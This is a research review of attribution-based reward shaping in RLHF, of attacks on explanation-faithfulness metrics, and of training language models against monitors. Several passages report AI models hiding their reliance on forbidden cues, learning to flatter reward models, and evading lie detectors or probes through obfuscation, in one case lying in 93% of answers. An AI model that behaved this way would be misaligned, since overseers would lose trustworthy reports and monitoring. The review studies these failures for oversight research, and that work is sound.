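$$R_t = -\beta k_t + \alpha\,\phi_t + (1-\alpha)\,r\,[t = T].$$

The first term is a standard penalty for drifting from the original language model. $\phi_t$ is the Shapley value of the unit that ends at token $t$, or zero if no unit ends there. The bracket equals 1 at the last token and 0 elsewhere. Setting $\alpha = 0$ gives ordinary RLHF, and setting $\alpha = 1$ replaces the final reward with the Shapley values.

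For example, an answer might have two spans, A and B, that score 0.6 and 0.1 alone and 1.0 together. A adds 0.6 if it comes first and $1.0 - 0.1 = 0.9$ if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.75. B adds 0.1 or 0.4, so its Shapley value is 0.25. With $\alpha = 0.8$, the language model receives $0.8 \times 0.75 = 0.6$ at the end of A. At the end of B it receives $0.8 \times 0.25 = 0.2$ plus the remaining fifth of the ordinary reward, $0.2 \times 1.0 = 0.2$, for a total of 0.4. The rewards for the two spans add up to 1.0, the same as without the attribution.

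Cao and colleagues tested three tasks: continuing film reviews in a positive tone (with GPT-2 small), summarising Reddit posts (Pythia-1B) and following instructions (the 7-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA). They trained the models with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and compared SCAR with three alternatives. The first gave the whole reward at the end, the second spread it evenly over the tokens, and the third divided it among them according to the reward model's attention weights, which determine how much the model draws on each token. The table gives average rewards on test prompts over five runs, as listed in *Towards better dense rewards in Reinforcement Learning Applications* (Zhang, 2025), a research proposal by one of SCAR's co-authors.

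| Task | Reward at the end | Spread evenly | Divided by attention | SCAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 6.86 | 7.73 | 8.48 | 9.27 |
| Summaries | 1.60 | 1.68 | 2.85 | 4.35 |
| Instructions | 6.93 | 6.17 | 6.59 | 7.31 |

The even split controls for the possibility that SCAR's gain came merely from giving rewards earlier. Spreading the reward evenly hardly helped on summaries and made results worse on instructions, so how the reward is divided seems to matter.

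These scores come from the same reward models that supplied the training signal, so they can't measure improvements that the reward models miss. As a separate check, other language models compared the answers. They preferred SCAR's summaries to those from ordinary RLHF 61.2% of the time, and its responses to instructions 56.3% of the time. Against the attention method, the figures were 60.3% and 54.9%. These preferences are real but moderate, given that the reward for summaries had more than doubled.

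The amount of compute needed depends on the size of the units. On the summarisation task, 1,000 training steps took 48 GPU-hours with tokens as units and 7 with phrases, and the two versions reached similar rewards. Per GPU-hour, phrases produced more reward than any of the alternatives, while tokens did worse than the attention method. The token version took too much compute to run more than once.

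### Combining SHAP and LIME

Koo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Explainable Dense Reward Shapes via Bayesian Optimization*, treat attributions as noisy estimates and combine several. For each token, they compute a SHAP score and a LIME score by masking parts of the answer and querying the reward model. They use a softmax to turn each set of scores into positive shares that sum to one, then multiply the shares by the reward. The final reward signal is a weighted mix of these per-token rewards and the ordinary reward.

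Softmax can give a token a reward of the wrong sign. Suppose two tokens contribute 2 and −1 to a total reward of 1. Their softmax shares are about 0.95 and 0.05, so the harmful token still receives a small reward. If they contribute 1 and −2, the shares are the same but the total is −1, so the helpful token receives almost the whole penalty. SCAR avoids this by using the signed Shapley values directly as rewards.

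Bayesian optimisation, a search method for settings that take a lot of time or computation to test, chooses the weights of the mix. It fits a statistical model to the results so far to decide which weights to try next. Each of the 25 trials trains the language model briefly on 80 samples and measures the average reward on validation prompts. A full training run then uses the best weights.

The researchers trained the 7-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA on HH-RLHF, a dataset of helpful conversations, and a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 on UltraFeedback, a dataset of rated answers. The table gives the average reward on test prompts and how often, after correcting for length, a judge model chose the answers over those from before reinforcement learning.

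| Training reward | HH-RLHF, reward | HH-RLHF, win rate (%) | UltraFeedback, reward | UltraFeedback, win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward at the end | 5.94 | 48.7 | 4.35 | 57.6 |
| Attention | 6.24 | 51.4 | 4.42 | 61.4 |
| SHAP | 5.91 | 54.0 | 4.46 | 53.8 |
| LIME | 5.86 | 54.4 | 4.46 | 59.2 |
| SHAP and LIME, tuned | 6.58 | 56.3 | 4.51 | 64.8 |
| SHAP, LIME and attention, tuned | 5.74 | 51.0 | 4.44 | 59.6 |

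The tuned mix of SHAP and LIME did well on both datasets. Adding attention made the results worse, although the search could have given attention a weight of zero. Koo and colleagues conclude that 25 trials were probably too few to explore the larger set of combinations. The search also adds computation on top of the explanations themselves, which can take up to $k^2$ queries to the reward model for an answer of $k$ tokens.

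SHAP alone is the closest of these methods to SCAR, but on HH-RLHF it achieved no higher reward than ordinary RLHF. The results for attention also conflict. It did worse than ordinary RLHF in Cao and colleagues' experiment and better in Koo and colleagues', although both papers used the same reward model for this task and similar language models. Details of the training set-up may therefore matter as much as the choice of attribution. Independent replication would help settle this, but no other team seems to have repeated either experiment by late 2026.

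### Why the best policy stays the same

Both papers also offer a theoretical guarantee. A policy is a rule for choosing the next token, which here means the language model with a particular set of weights. Cao and colleagues prove that the policy with the highest expected reward is the same with and without the Shapley values. The proof adds up the rewards for a complete answer:

$$\sum_t R_t = -\beta\sum_t k_t + \alpha\sum_t \phi_t + (1-\alpha)\,r = -\beta\sum_t k_t + r.$$

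The second equality holds because Shapley values sum to the score they divide. Every answer therefore receives the same total reward as in ordinary RLHF. This leaves each policy's expected total unchanged, so the best policy can't change either.

The proof requires that the attributions sum to the original reward and that later rewards count as much as earlier ones. Many reinforcement learning systems discount later rewards, which would favour answers that put their high-scoring phrases first. Both papers avoid this by using no discount.

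The proof uses only the sum of the Shapley values, so an even split or a random one with the same sum would also satisfy it. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect faster learning. It also implies that the large differences in SCAR's results came from how far training had progressed, since all four methods would have reached the same expected reward if each had found the best policy.

The same guarantee preserves the reward model's flaws. Suppose span B is flattery that adds nothing for the reader. Under ordinary RLHF, leaving it out lowers the reward from 1.0 to 0.6. With $\alpha = 1$, leaving it out loses B's 0.25 and also reduces A's Shapley value from 0.75 to 0.6. The total loss is again 0.4, so the incentive to flatter is unchanged, and a language model that learns faster may learn to flatter sooner.

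A film review from Cao and colleagues shows how attributions pass on a reward model's preferences. The review called some scenes "disturbing to sit through" but praised the story overall. The reward model, a sentiment classifier, marked down the words about disturbing scenes, so SCAR gave them negative rewards. This is correct if the task asks only for positive reviews, but a developer who wanted balanced reviews would have the wrong reward model, and dividing its score among the words would not correct its preferences.

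Nath, Bagheri Garakani and colleagues (2026) argue in *Owen-Shapley Policy Optimization* that using attribution to divide the reward can help against such exploits. When every token gets equal credit, a useless phrase in a good answer gains as much as the useful ones. Attribution can remove that accidental credit if the reward model gives the useless phrase a low score, but will preserve it if the score is high.

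Koo and colleagues suggest that attributions reduce overfitting to the reward model. Their results on HH-RLHF support this, since training with SHAP led to about the same reward as ordinary RLHF but more wins in comparisons. On UltraFeedback, it led to higher reward but fewer wins, as would be expected from overfitting. The theorem gives no reason to expect attributions to reduce overfitting.

### Where the guarantee can fail in training

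The proof compares total rewards, but PPO credits each token only with the rewards from that token onwards. This is normally harmless because later tokens can't change earlier rewards. But they can when the rewards are Shapley values, since the value of span A depends on whether span B follows it.

Suppose B largely repeats A. Alone, A scores 0.6 and B scores 0.5, but together they score only 0.5 because of the repetition. The Shapley values are 0.3 for A and 0.2 for B. The best answer stops after A and earns 0.6. But with $\alpha = 1$, a language model that has just written A gets nothing more for stopping and 0.2 for adding B. Adding B also cuts A's reward from 0.6 to 0.3, but PPO doesn't count that loss against B, so it reinforces the repetition. With $\alpha = 0.8$, adding B still earns 0.14 more than stopping from that point.

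Both papers cite a 1999 theorem by Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showing that certain extra rewards leave the best policy unchanged. The theorem requires those rewards to depend only on the situation before and after each step, which for a language model means the text so far. Shapley values computed on the finished answer don't meet that requirement, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that they preserve the best policy. Neither paper measures how often they change it, though SCAR's higher final rewards suggest that any change did little harm on the tasks tested.

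Exact Shapley values take too much computation for long answers, so both papers use Owen values, which group neighbouring units and skip the orderings that would split a group. Owen values are in general only an approximation of Shapley values, as Cao and colleagues say, although Koo and colleagues describe the two as equivalent. Suppose an answer has three sentences and earns a reward of 1 if at least two of them are present, and 0 otherwise. By symmetry, each sentence has a Shapley value of ⅓. If the first two form a group, their Owen values are ½ each and the third sentence's is 0.

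These Owen values still sum to 1, so the total reward is correct even though its division isn't. Other approximations can get the total wrong too. LIME's coefficients for the toy spam filter sum to 0.94, although the output rose by only 0.8. Koo and colleagues' proof assumes that such sums are approximately right, and their softmax step then makes the shares sum to 1. Without such a correction, the best policy can change, but if the attributions' sum differs from the true reward by at most $\delta$ on every answer, the policy that looks best falls short of the true best by at most $2\alpha\delta$.

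### Scores for incomplete answers

Reward models learn from complete answers, so an answer full of blanks is unlike anything in their training data. In the two-span example, suppose the reward model wrongly gives B alone 0.9 instead of 0.1. The Shapley values become 0.35 for A and 0.65 for B. The total is still 1.0, but most of the credit now goes to the less useful span.

Cao and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes meaningful scores for partial answers, which a program that only checks the final answer to a mathematics problem can't provide. Nath and colleagues say that standard preference reward models can't either. Cao and colleagues note that a better way to score a subset would be to keep its units, let the language model fill the gaps many times, and average the rewards. They use blanks as a practical substitute. *Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning*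 (2026) takes a related approach, training a model to predict each token's value with the help of alternative continuations. The model's accuracy improves with more continuations, with diminishing returns.

Some tasks, such as writing product searches, avoid the difficulty. People often search with fragments like "blue midi dress", so a search engine can sensibly score part of a query. Nath and colleagues trained language models to write product searches, using the quality of the search results as the reward. Their method tests only groups of consecutive phrases, which keeps the number of queries roughly proportional to the number of phrases. On fashion searches, it reached a ranking score of 85% in about 400 training steps, while GRPO needed more than 800. GRPO, a common alternative to PPO, samples several answers to a prompt, compares each one's reward with the group's average, and gives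 every token in an answer the same credit.

Wu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution*, tested directly how much the replacement for a missing word matters. Their method, P2T, starts from a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution rather than the whole. It estimates how the score would change if a neutral token replaced token $i$:

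$$I_i \approx \nabla_{e_i} R \cdot (e_i - e_{\text{null}}),$$

where $e_i$ and $e_{\text{null}}$ are the vectors that represent the two tokens inside the reward model. One backward pass through the network gives the estimates for every token in a step. This is much cheaper than querying the model for each subset, but it needs white-box access to the reward model.

On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, GRPO with a reward for correct final answers reached an average of 48.0% on seven mathematics benchmarks. Adding the step scores raised this to 50.6%, and dividing them among tokens raised it to 53.8%. Those results used a padding token as the neutral token. Using the end-of-response token instead lowered accuracy to 50.3%, which eliminated the benefit of dividing the scores. The researchers think this token affects the process reward model's judgement because it signals that a response is complete.

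In a good step, P2T gives more reward to tokens that strongly influenced the step's score, whether they raised or lowered it. Including the direction of influence reduced accuracy to 52.6%. The researchers suggest this happened because positive and negative contributions were unbalanced within steps, but the estimates may instead be better at identifying influential tokens than at showing whether those tokens raised or lowered the score.

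### Weighting tokens by importance

Unlike mathematics, preference training usually has no answers that a program can check. *Grad2Reward* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses a frozen, pre-training copy of the model being trained as a judge, and divides the judge's verdict among tokens with gradients. On research questions, Llama-3.1-8B scored 68.9 with this method and 65.9 with ordinary GRPO, as graded by a stronger model not used in training.

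Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients*, argue that ordinary attributions answer a slightly different question from the one that matters in training. An attribution compares a word with a blank. A language model, however, chooses between words, so training should depend on whether this word beats the others it might have written. Their method, DATC, uses the reward model's gradients to estimate $d_t$, the effect on the reward of making token $t$ more likely. It then multiplies GRPO's credit for the answer, $A$, by a weight for each token:

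$$w_t = T\,\mathrm{softmax}_t\!\left(\frac{A\,d_t}{\tau}\right),$$

where $T$ is the number of tokens and $\tau$ controls how evenly the weights are spread. The weights average 1, and the main experiments cap them at 4. In a good answer, the words that raise the reward get the most reinforcement. In a bad one, the words that lower it get the most suppression.

The experiments compared several methods on Qwen3-14B, starting from the lightly fine-tuned base model. RED, an earlier method, rewards each token according to how much the reward model's score changes when that token is added to the answer. The last two columns give win rates on two sets of open-ended prompts.

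| Method | Reward model's score | AlpacaEval (%) | Arena-Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, equal weights | 10.87 | 37.4 | 28.5 |
| P2T | 10.96 | 36.4 | 29.7 |
| RED | 6.14 | 13.2 | 22.3 |
| DATC | 13.35 | 49.6 | 39.3 |
| DATC with weights shuffled | 10.73 | 32.6 | 27.0 |

P2T brought no clear benefit here, despite its large gains in mathematics. The reward model scored whole responses instead of reasoning steps, so this isn't a replication of the original experiment. RED did much worse than equal weights, even though its differences between successive scores depend only on the text so far, which is the form the 1999 theorem requires. This may be because RED relies on scores for unfinished answers, but the experiment doesn't test that.

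The shuffled version keeps the same set of weights but assigns them to random tokens within each answer, and the whole gain disappears. DATC's benefit therefore depends on which tokens get the large weights. Neither SCAR nor P2T reports this control. DATC adds only 6% to 9% to GPU time.

The gains were much smaller on the version of Qwen3-14B that its developers had already trained to follow instructions. The reward model's score rose from 13.75 to 14.43, and varied by only 0.09 between runs. AlpacaEval rose by 0.9 points and Arena-Hard by 1.3, both less than the variation between runs. Better credit assignment clearly raised the reward model's score here, but the two benchmarks, which use other judges, showed no clear improvement.

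## Stress tests in which the explanation score is the target

The experiments described so far used attributions to improve something else, such as accuracy or a reward. Researchers have also optimised the scores meant to measure how faithful an explanation is. One team achieved a better score with randomly chosen highlights than any ordinary method had. Another produced image maps with record scores, using a technique that also worked on a completely black picture. Several others trained language models to explain their own answers more faithfully and also raised their scores, but one team found no improvement when it measured the result with a different attribution method.

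### Scoring an explanation by removing words

The usual tests of faithfulness remove parts of the input and record what happens to the output. Comprehensiveness is the fall in the model's confidence when someone removes the highlighted words. Sufficiency is the change in confidence when only the highlighted words remain. If $x$ is the full text, $e$ the highlighted words, $x \setminus e$ the rest, and $f$ the model's confidence in its original answer, then

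$$\text{comprehensiveness} = f(x) - f(x \setminus e), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = f(e) - f(x).$$

*Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues, 2023) uses this form, in which higher scores are better for both measures. Other papers give sufficiency the opposite sign. Jacovi and Goldberg trace both measures to two 2019 papers that generalised earlier tests based on erasing words.

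A classifier is 70% confident that the film review "I like this movie. The acting is great." is positive. Without the highlighted words, its confidence drops to 40%, so the highlights score $0.7 - 0.4 = 0.3$. If someone changes the classifier only so that its confidence that the shortened review is positive falls to zero, the score rises to 0.7, the maximum for this review. The classifier's answer for the full review and the highlighted words stay the same.

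The two measures can also give conflicting results. If a review contains both "superb" and "wonderful", and either word alone is enough for full confidence, then highlighting only "superb" gets a perfect score on sufficiency but zero on comprehensiveness. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) notes that published definitions of faithfulness rank the same pair of explanations differently.

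Sarpong and Commey describe another test, which checks whether the attributions add up to the change in output. Complete methods such as SHAP pass it automatically. The impossibility theorem also covers these methods, so a perfect result on this test is possible however the model behaves near the input.

### Random highlights with a high score

Hsia and colleagues wrapped ordinary text classifiers in a program that inflates both measures. The program contains a detector, a second language model trained to tell whether a text is complete, consists only of highlighted words, or has had its highlighted words removed. In the last two cases the detector also guesses which label the classifier gave the full text. The program then acts as follows:

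- For a complete text, it passes on the classifier's own answer.
- For highlighted words alone, it reports full confidence in the guessed label.
- For a text without its highlighted words, it reports zero confidence in that label.

The highlights were the 10% of words with the highest attributions. The table gives the results on film reviews. The sum of the two measures can't exceed 1, because $f(x)$ cancels out and leaves the difference between two probabilities.

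| Source of the highlights | Comprehensiveness, original | Comprehensiveness, wrapped | Sum of both, original | Sum of both, wrapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.18 | 0.89 | 0.07 | 0.80 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.26 | 0.83 | 0.18 | 0.74 |
| LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 | 0.37 | 0.82 |
| Random words | 0.01 | 0.65 | −0.05 | 0.77 |

The classifier's F1 score, a measure of accuracy, stayed at 92.4 throughout. Random highlights, which have nothing to do with the classifier, ended up scoring well above the original score of every real method. On two of the other four datasets, F1 fell by up to 1.5 points, probably because the detector sometimes misclassified a complete text as a masked one.

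The trick works because masked texts look different from real ones. A review with a tenth of its words missing has gaps that no reviewer would leave, and a handful of isolated words looks even less like a review. On film reviews, the detector identified the right case 85% to 94% of the time. A model can therefore behave differently during the test than it does on real reviews, and the test does not measure its behaviour on real reviews.

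Training a model directly for comprehensiveness could have a similar effect to deliberately adding such a detector, because it lowers the model's confidence on masked text. Hsia and colleagues also cite other researchers who built classifiers whose LIME and SHAP attributions omit the feature the classifiers rely on.

A low score is ambiguous as well. The original film-review classifier was still 78% confident on average without the highlighted words. Long reviews are repetitive, so removing even a perfectly chosen tenth of the words may make little difference.

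One proposed solution is to train the model on masked texts so that they are no longer unfamiliar. Another is to delete the highlighted words from the whole dataset, retrain, and measure how much accuracy falls. Hsia and colleagues object that the retrained model is no longer the one people wanted to explain.

They also tested EVAL-X, a benchmark that scores explanations with a separate evaluator model trained on randomly masked texts. The benchmark is meant to detect explanations that merely encode the answer. For example, a system could highlight a full stop in every positive review and a comma in every negative one. The system's own classifier could predict the label from this code, but the evaluator could not, so the evaluator's accuracy would drop.

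Hsia and colleagues got past this test by taking the classifier's answer and highlighting the words in the review that were most typical of that label in the training data. With ten highlighted words, the evaluator was right 83.7% of the time. With 100 words, it was right 92.4% of the time, almost the same as the classifier's 92.5%. These words may be good evidence that a review is positive. However, any classifier that gave the same answer would have received the same highlights, so the highlights can't show how a particular classifier reached its answer.

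Scores may also lose their value when nobody tries to inflate them. Schuff, Adel and colleagues (2022), in *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation*, asked crowd workers to rate ten systems from a public question-answering leaderboard. These systems answer questions and select the sentences that support their answers, and the leaderboard scores the selections by how much they overlap with sentences chosen by annotators. The scores correlated poorly with the crowd workers' ratings and became less informative the more people used them. The ratings reflect how good an explanation seems to readers, so this is evidence about plausibility and usefulness more than faithfulness.

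### Image maps that take another route through the network

Unlike Hsia and colleagues, who changed the model and kept the highlights, Zhang and McMillan (2025) optimised the highlights for a fixed model in *Beyond Output Faithfulness*. They worked with image classifiers, for which the usual tests are insertion and deletion. Insertion starts from a blank image, adds the pixels back with the most important first, and averages the probability of the original class over all steps. Deletion removes the most important pixels first, so a lower average is better.

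The method uses the model's gradients to search for the pixels that produce the highest class score when the rest of the image is blank. It does this for selections of five sizes, from a tenth of the image to nine tenths, with each smaller selection inside the next larger one. It then averages the five selections to produce the attribution map.

On ImageNet, a standard set of photographs, these maps scored 0.73 on insertion with the VGG16 network and 0.85 with ResNet50, compared with 0.49 and 0.57 for the best existing methods. By the usual reading of these scores, the optimised maps were by far the most faithful, yet they consisted of scattered fragments.

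Zhang and McMillan then ran the same optimiser on a black image and set a particular class as the target, such as a breed of dog. The optimiser blends each pixel with a plain reference colour, so the map can create a pattern even when the image has none. Five convolutional networks predicted the target class in 93% to 100% of cases. A high insertion score can therefore come from patterns that the optimiser creates rather than from the photograph.

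In a second test, the researchers switched off channels (groups of units that respond to one feature) in a late layer of the network. For each photograph, they repeatedly chose the channel whose loss most reduced the probability of the predicted class, until that probability had halved. They then repeated the insertion test with those channels off. If a map's score depends on the same features as the original prediction, most of that score should disappear. The table gives the results for VGG16.

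| Method | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion score left without the channels (%) | Requested class from a black image (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.45 | 0.10 | 39 | not tested |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.10 | 0.04 | 36 | not tested |
| Optimised map | 0.73 | 0.19 | 79 | 94.7 |
| Optimised map, VM filter | 0.51 | 0.12 | 36 | 0.1 |
| Optimised map, IBM filter | 0.57 | 0.08 | 42 | 0.1 |
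| Optimised map, AVM filter | 0.56 | 0.08 | 42 | 95.2 |

The unfiltered map kept 79% of its score. Switching off the same number of random channels left every method's score almost unchanged, so the other methods' losses came from the particular channels that had been switched off. Zhang and McMillan call the effect pathway rerouting, meaning that the optimised pixels lead the network to the same class through different internal features. An insertion score depends only on outputs, so it doesn't show which route the network took.

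The filters in the table restrict the optimiser. The strictest, VM, blocks any update that would move an internal activation further from its value on the original photograph. It loses most of the gain in insertion score but returns the other two tests to normal. IBM blocks only increases in units that were inactive on the original photograph, and keeps more of the gain. With AVM, a one-sided version of VM, the channel test looks normal on this network but the black-image test fails completely, so the channel test alone would not have revealed the problem.

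The deletion score would also have been a warning sign. The optimiser had targeted only insertion, and its maps scored worse on deletion than those from Grad-CAM or Integrated Gradients. But the two measures also rank methods differently when nobody has optimised them. Integrated Gradients had the best deletion score and the worst insertion score of all the methods tested on ImageNet.

The channel test requires white-box access. A similar test on a vision transformer, which used image patches instead of channels, did not distinguish the optimised maps from those of two existing methods. Zhang and McMillan say their measures can rank methods but can't certify any of them, because blanking most of the image changes the network's internal state even when the map is faithful.

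### Training for agreement between answer and explanation

Attribution methods can check whether a language model's answer and its explanation of that answer depend on the same words in the question. Admoni and colleagues used this check as a training signal. For each multiple-choice question, they computed how much each word contributed to the probability of the model's answer, then did the same for each of five sampled explanations. An explanation's agreement score is the rank correlation between its attributions and the answer's, which ranges from −1 to 1. They trained the model to prefer the explanation with the highest score to the one with the lowest.

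On a set of commonsense questions, with LIME as the attribution method, average agreement for Llama-3.1-8B rose from 0.18 to 0.21, and agreement for the worst of the five explanations rose from 0.05 to 0.08. Accuracy fell from 70.3% to 69.7%. Training on the best explanations without the rejected ones reduced average agreement to 0.11. Agreement also rose on questions from another dataset, from 0.19 to 0.22. For Qwen2.5-7B, a model from a different family, agreement for the worst explanations barely changed and the median fell from 0.24 to 0.23.

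The researchers also checked the result with measures they had not used in training. Cosine similarity, another way to compare two sets of attributions, improved from 0.08 to 0.10. But when they trained with a version of Integrated Gradients and measured agreement with LIME, the score stayed at 0.18, and for a smaller Llama model it went from 0.194 to 0.192. The gains also largely disappeared when they swapped the two methods.

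Admoni and colleagues conclude that the two methods capture different notions of importance. They argue that training did not exploit quirks of one method, because that would have made cosine similarity worse. This argument is weak because cosine similarity uses the same LIME attributions and would share their errors.

Across 10,880 questions, LIME and Integrated Gradients ranked the same explanation first out of five about 20% of the time, and their top threes overlapped by about 60%. Two random rankings of five explanations would agree just as often, though the paper describes this as moderate agreement. At least one of the methods is therefore a poor guide to which explanation is more faithful, and the experiment can't show which.

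### Training a model to name what mattered

A more direct approach is to change the input and see whether the model's answer changes. In *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025) replaced each word of a text in turn with a redaction marker, found the word whose redaction most reduced the probability of the model's answer, and trained the model to name that word. They counted an explanation as faithful if redacting the named word changed the answer.

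For short posts labelled as positive or negative, the share of faithful explanations rose from 12% to 30% for a 7-billion-parameter model and from 14% to 26% for a 13-billion-parameter model. The explanations used for training scored only 34% and 30%, because removing a single word often isn't enough to change the answer. Training on correct labels instead of explanations made almost no difference. On news topics, however, the smaller model's share fell from 25% to 20%.

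Training and testing both relied on redaction, so a model could also score better by becoming more sensitive to the redaction marker. Another test involved no redaction. The researchers asked models that had learned to name important words to rewrite a sentence so that their own answer would change, and the models did this better than before training. The larger model's explanations also improved by 7 and 4 percentage points on two tasks it had not been trained to explain. Together, these results are better evidence of a general improvement than a higher score on the original test.

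In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) inserted a word or a hint into a question and used reinforcement learning to train the model to mention the insertion in its explanation when, and only when, it changed the model's answer. In one example, they inserted "secretly" into a question about why Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report. If the word changes the answer from "to be helpful" to "to take credit", the explanation should mention it. The model earned a reward of 1 for following the rule and 0 otherwise. Half of the insertions in the data had changed the answer, so a model that always or never mentioned the insertion would earn only half the maximum reward.

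The correlation between whether an insertion changed the answer and whether the explanation mentioned it rose from near zero to between 0.40 and 0.66, depending on the model and the type of insertion. The researchers also looked for signs of gaming and found that the models did not copy more of the question, but their explanations became shorter, especially those that didn't mention the insertion.

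The skill transferred poorly to new types of influence, which suggests that the models had not learned to report whatever influenced them. Llama-3.1-8B, trained on neutral words, reached a correlation of only 0.18 on hints such as "My teacher believes the answer is A". Training on hints did not help with neutral words, and Qwen3-8B showed no transfer in either direction.

The labels are also a problem, because Cheah and colleagues recorded only once, before training, which insertions changed the answer. They acknowledge that part of the gain may come from the model's answers moving closer to these old labels. The paper is also inconsistent about whether the final scores use the trained model's answers or the original ones. Rerunning all the questions on the trained model and reporting both scores would show how much the explanations improved.

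*RewardExplainer* (2026) applies a similar loop to reward models. It trains a language model to describe which features of an answer a reward model prefers, using feedback from tests that strengthen or weaken those features. Because these tests supply the feedback, they can't also serve as the independent check, so this method needs a separate one too.

### Telling a reward model what an answer depended on

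Ordinary preference training can make explanations less faithful, because a reward model scores only the text of an answer. *Truthful or Fabricated?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, 2025) demonstrated this with two tasks in which the prompt contains something the model must not use. In the first, the model gets a mathematics problem and its solution, with an instruction not to consult the solution. In the second, it chooses a male or female pronoun in a sentence that names a profession, with an instruction not to rely on stereotypes.

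To detect whether the model had used a forbidden cue, the researchers replaced the cue and ran the model again. They swapped the solution for one to an unrelated problem, or the profession for a neutral word like "person". Replacing the solution lowered the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B by 18 points, although its explanations hardly ever mentioned using it. Letting a reward model pick the best of 16 answers raised accuracy from 75.2% to 93.6%, while the share of answers that mentioned using the solution fell from 2.7% to 1.7%.

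To correct this, Ferreira and colleagues gave the reward model the result of the removal test. Whenever the test suggested that an answer depended on the cue, they added a sentence such as "I acknowledge that I used the SOLUTIONS part of the MATH BOOK" to the answer before the reward model scored it. The reward model needed no retraining, because it already gave lower scores to answers that admitted breaking the instructions.

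They tried two rules for adding the sentence. The simple rule adds it whenever removing the cue changes the answer. The stricter rule adds it only if removing the cue changes the answer from the one the cue suggests to a different one. The stricter rule excludes many changes that come from random sampling, but using it requires knowing which answer the cue suggests.

The table gives the percentage of unfaithful explanations after preference training with a 27-billion-parameter reward model. An explanation counts as unfaithful if the model follows the cue in its answer, no longer does so when the cue is removed, and doesn't mention the cue in its explanation. The "majority" columns use the most common of 16 sampled answers.

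| Training | Maths, single answer | Maths, majority | Pronouns, single answer | Pronouns, majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.8 | 27.2 | 13.7 | 14.1 |
| Ordinary reward model | 27.2 | 33.9 | 20.8 | 25.0 |
| With added sentence, simple rule | 28.3 | 35.2 | 10.7 | 7.5 |
| With added sentence, stricter rule | 23.6 | 32.5 | 12.3 | 11.7 |

The added sentence made a large difference for pronouns. For mathematics, the stricter rule helped slightly and the simple rule did not help. Every version of preference training made the mathematics explanations less faithful by the majority measure.

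The final evaluation was only partly independent of training, because it used the same removal test that had determined where to add the sentence. However, a language model that was not used in training judged whether explanations mentioned the cue. Its judgements matched human labels on 95% of mathematics answers and 79% of pronoun answers.

The design also makes it hard to say what the model learned. The researchers added the sentence to every answer that failed the removal test, including answers that had already admitted using the cue. The reward model therefore penalised use of the cue whether or not the answer admitted it. A model could then produce fewer unfaithful explanations by relying less on the cue, without admitting its use more often. But admissions were usually more common than under ordinary preference training, so less reliance and more frequent admission may both have contributed.

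The method also depends on knowing the forbidden cue in advance and being able to write a version of the prompt without it. Ferreira and colleagues suggest that another language model could find and remove such cues, but that model would still work from a list someone had drawn up.

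## Experiments that train on a monitor and then test it

When the same test both trains and grades a model, a higher grade may not mean better behaviour. Some experiments avoid this problem by measuring behaviour independently of the monitor used in training. A monitor is any tool that flags unwanted behaviour, such as a probe or a second language model that reads the first one's reasoning. After training a language model on the monitor's verdicts, researchers measure how often the behaviour occurs and how well the monitor still detects it.

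The results range from real improvement to hidden misbehaviour. In one study of lie detectors, the same procedure produced models that lied in 8% of their answers when the detector was good and in 93% when the detector was weak.

### Four possible outcomes

| | The monitor still works | The monitor no longer works |
|---|---|---|
| **The behaviour is gone** | Training succeeded, and the monitor can confirm it | The model behaves well, but a relapse would go unnoticed |
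| **The behaviour persists** | Training failed, but people can see that it failed | Obfuscation |

Counting the monitor's alarms can't distinguish success from obfuscation, because alarms become rare in both cases. Suppose a model lies in 40 of 100 answers and a monitor catches 90% of the lies, so it raises 36 alarms. After training, it raises only two. The model may now lie about twice in 100 answers, with the monitor still catching 90% of lies, or it may still lie 40 times, with the monitor catching only 5%.

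Most of these monitors need more access to the model than the attributions in earlier sections. A probe needs the model's activations, and a reasoning monitor needs the chain of thought, which a company may not show to its customers. Training can also change a probe's score without changing the text the model writes, because different activations can lead to the same words. This can't happen with occlusion scores or Shapley values, which depend only on outputs.

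The basic problem with attributions carries over, however, because a good score doesn't guarantee good behaviour.

### Probes for toxic answers

In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz (2025) trained probes to recognise when Gemma-3-1B, a small language model with no safety training, was writing something toxic. The model had to reply to toxic internet comments. A separate text classifier supplied the labels for the probes and later measured how often the trained model was toxic.

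They used the probes in two ways. For preference training, they sampled five replies to each comment and applied direct preference optimisation (DPO), with the reply that the probe scored as least toxic as the preferred one and the most toxic as the rejected one. For supervised fine-tuning, they trained the model to imitate the toxic comments themselves, as a developer might do with unfiltered web text, and added the probe's score to the loss:

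$$L = L_{\text{text}} + \lambda\, p_{\text{probe}}(h).$$

$L_{\text{text}}$ is the usual penalty for predicting the text badly, $h$ is the model's average activation at one layer, and $p_{\text{probe}}(h)$ is the probe's predicted probability of toxicity. The gradient passes through the probe into the model, so training directly changes the activations that the probe takes as input.

In the results table, AUC is the probability that a probe scores a random toxic example above a random harmless one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The researchers did not use the held-out probes in training, and they fitted the retrained probes to the finished model. Before training, 22% to 23% of replies were toxic.

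| Training | Toxic replies (%) | Held-out probes (AUC) | Retrained probes (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, text classifier | 11 | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| DPO, one probe | 14 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| DPO, ten probes | 15 | 0.994 | 0.992 |
| Fine-tuning, no probe | 38 | 0.957 | 0.958 |
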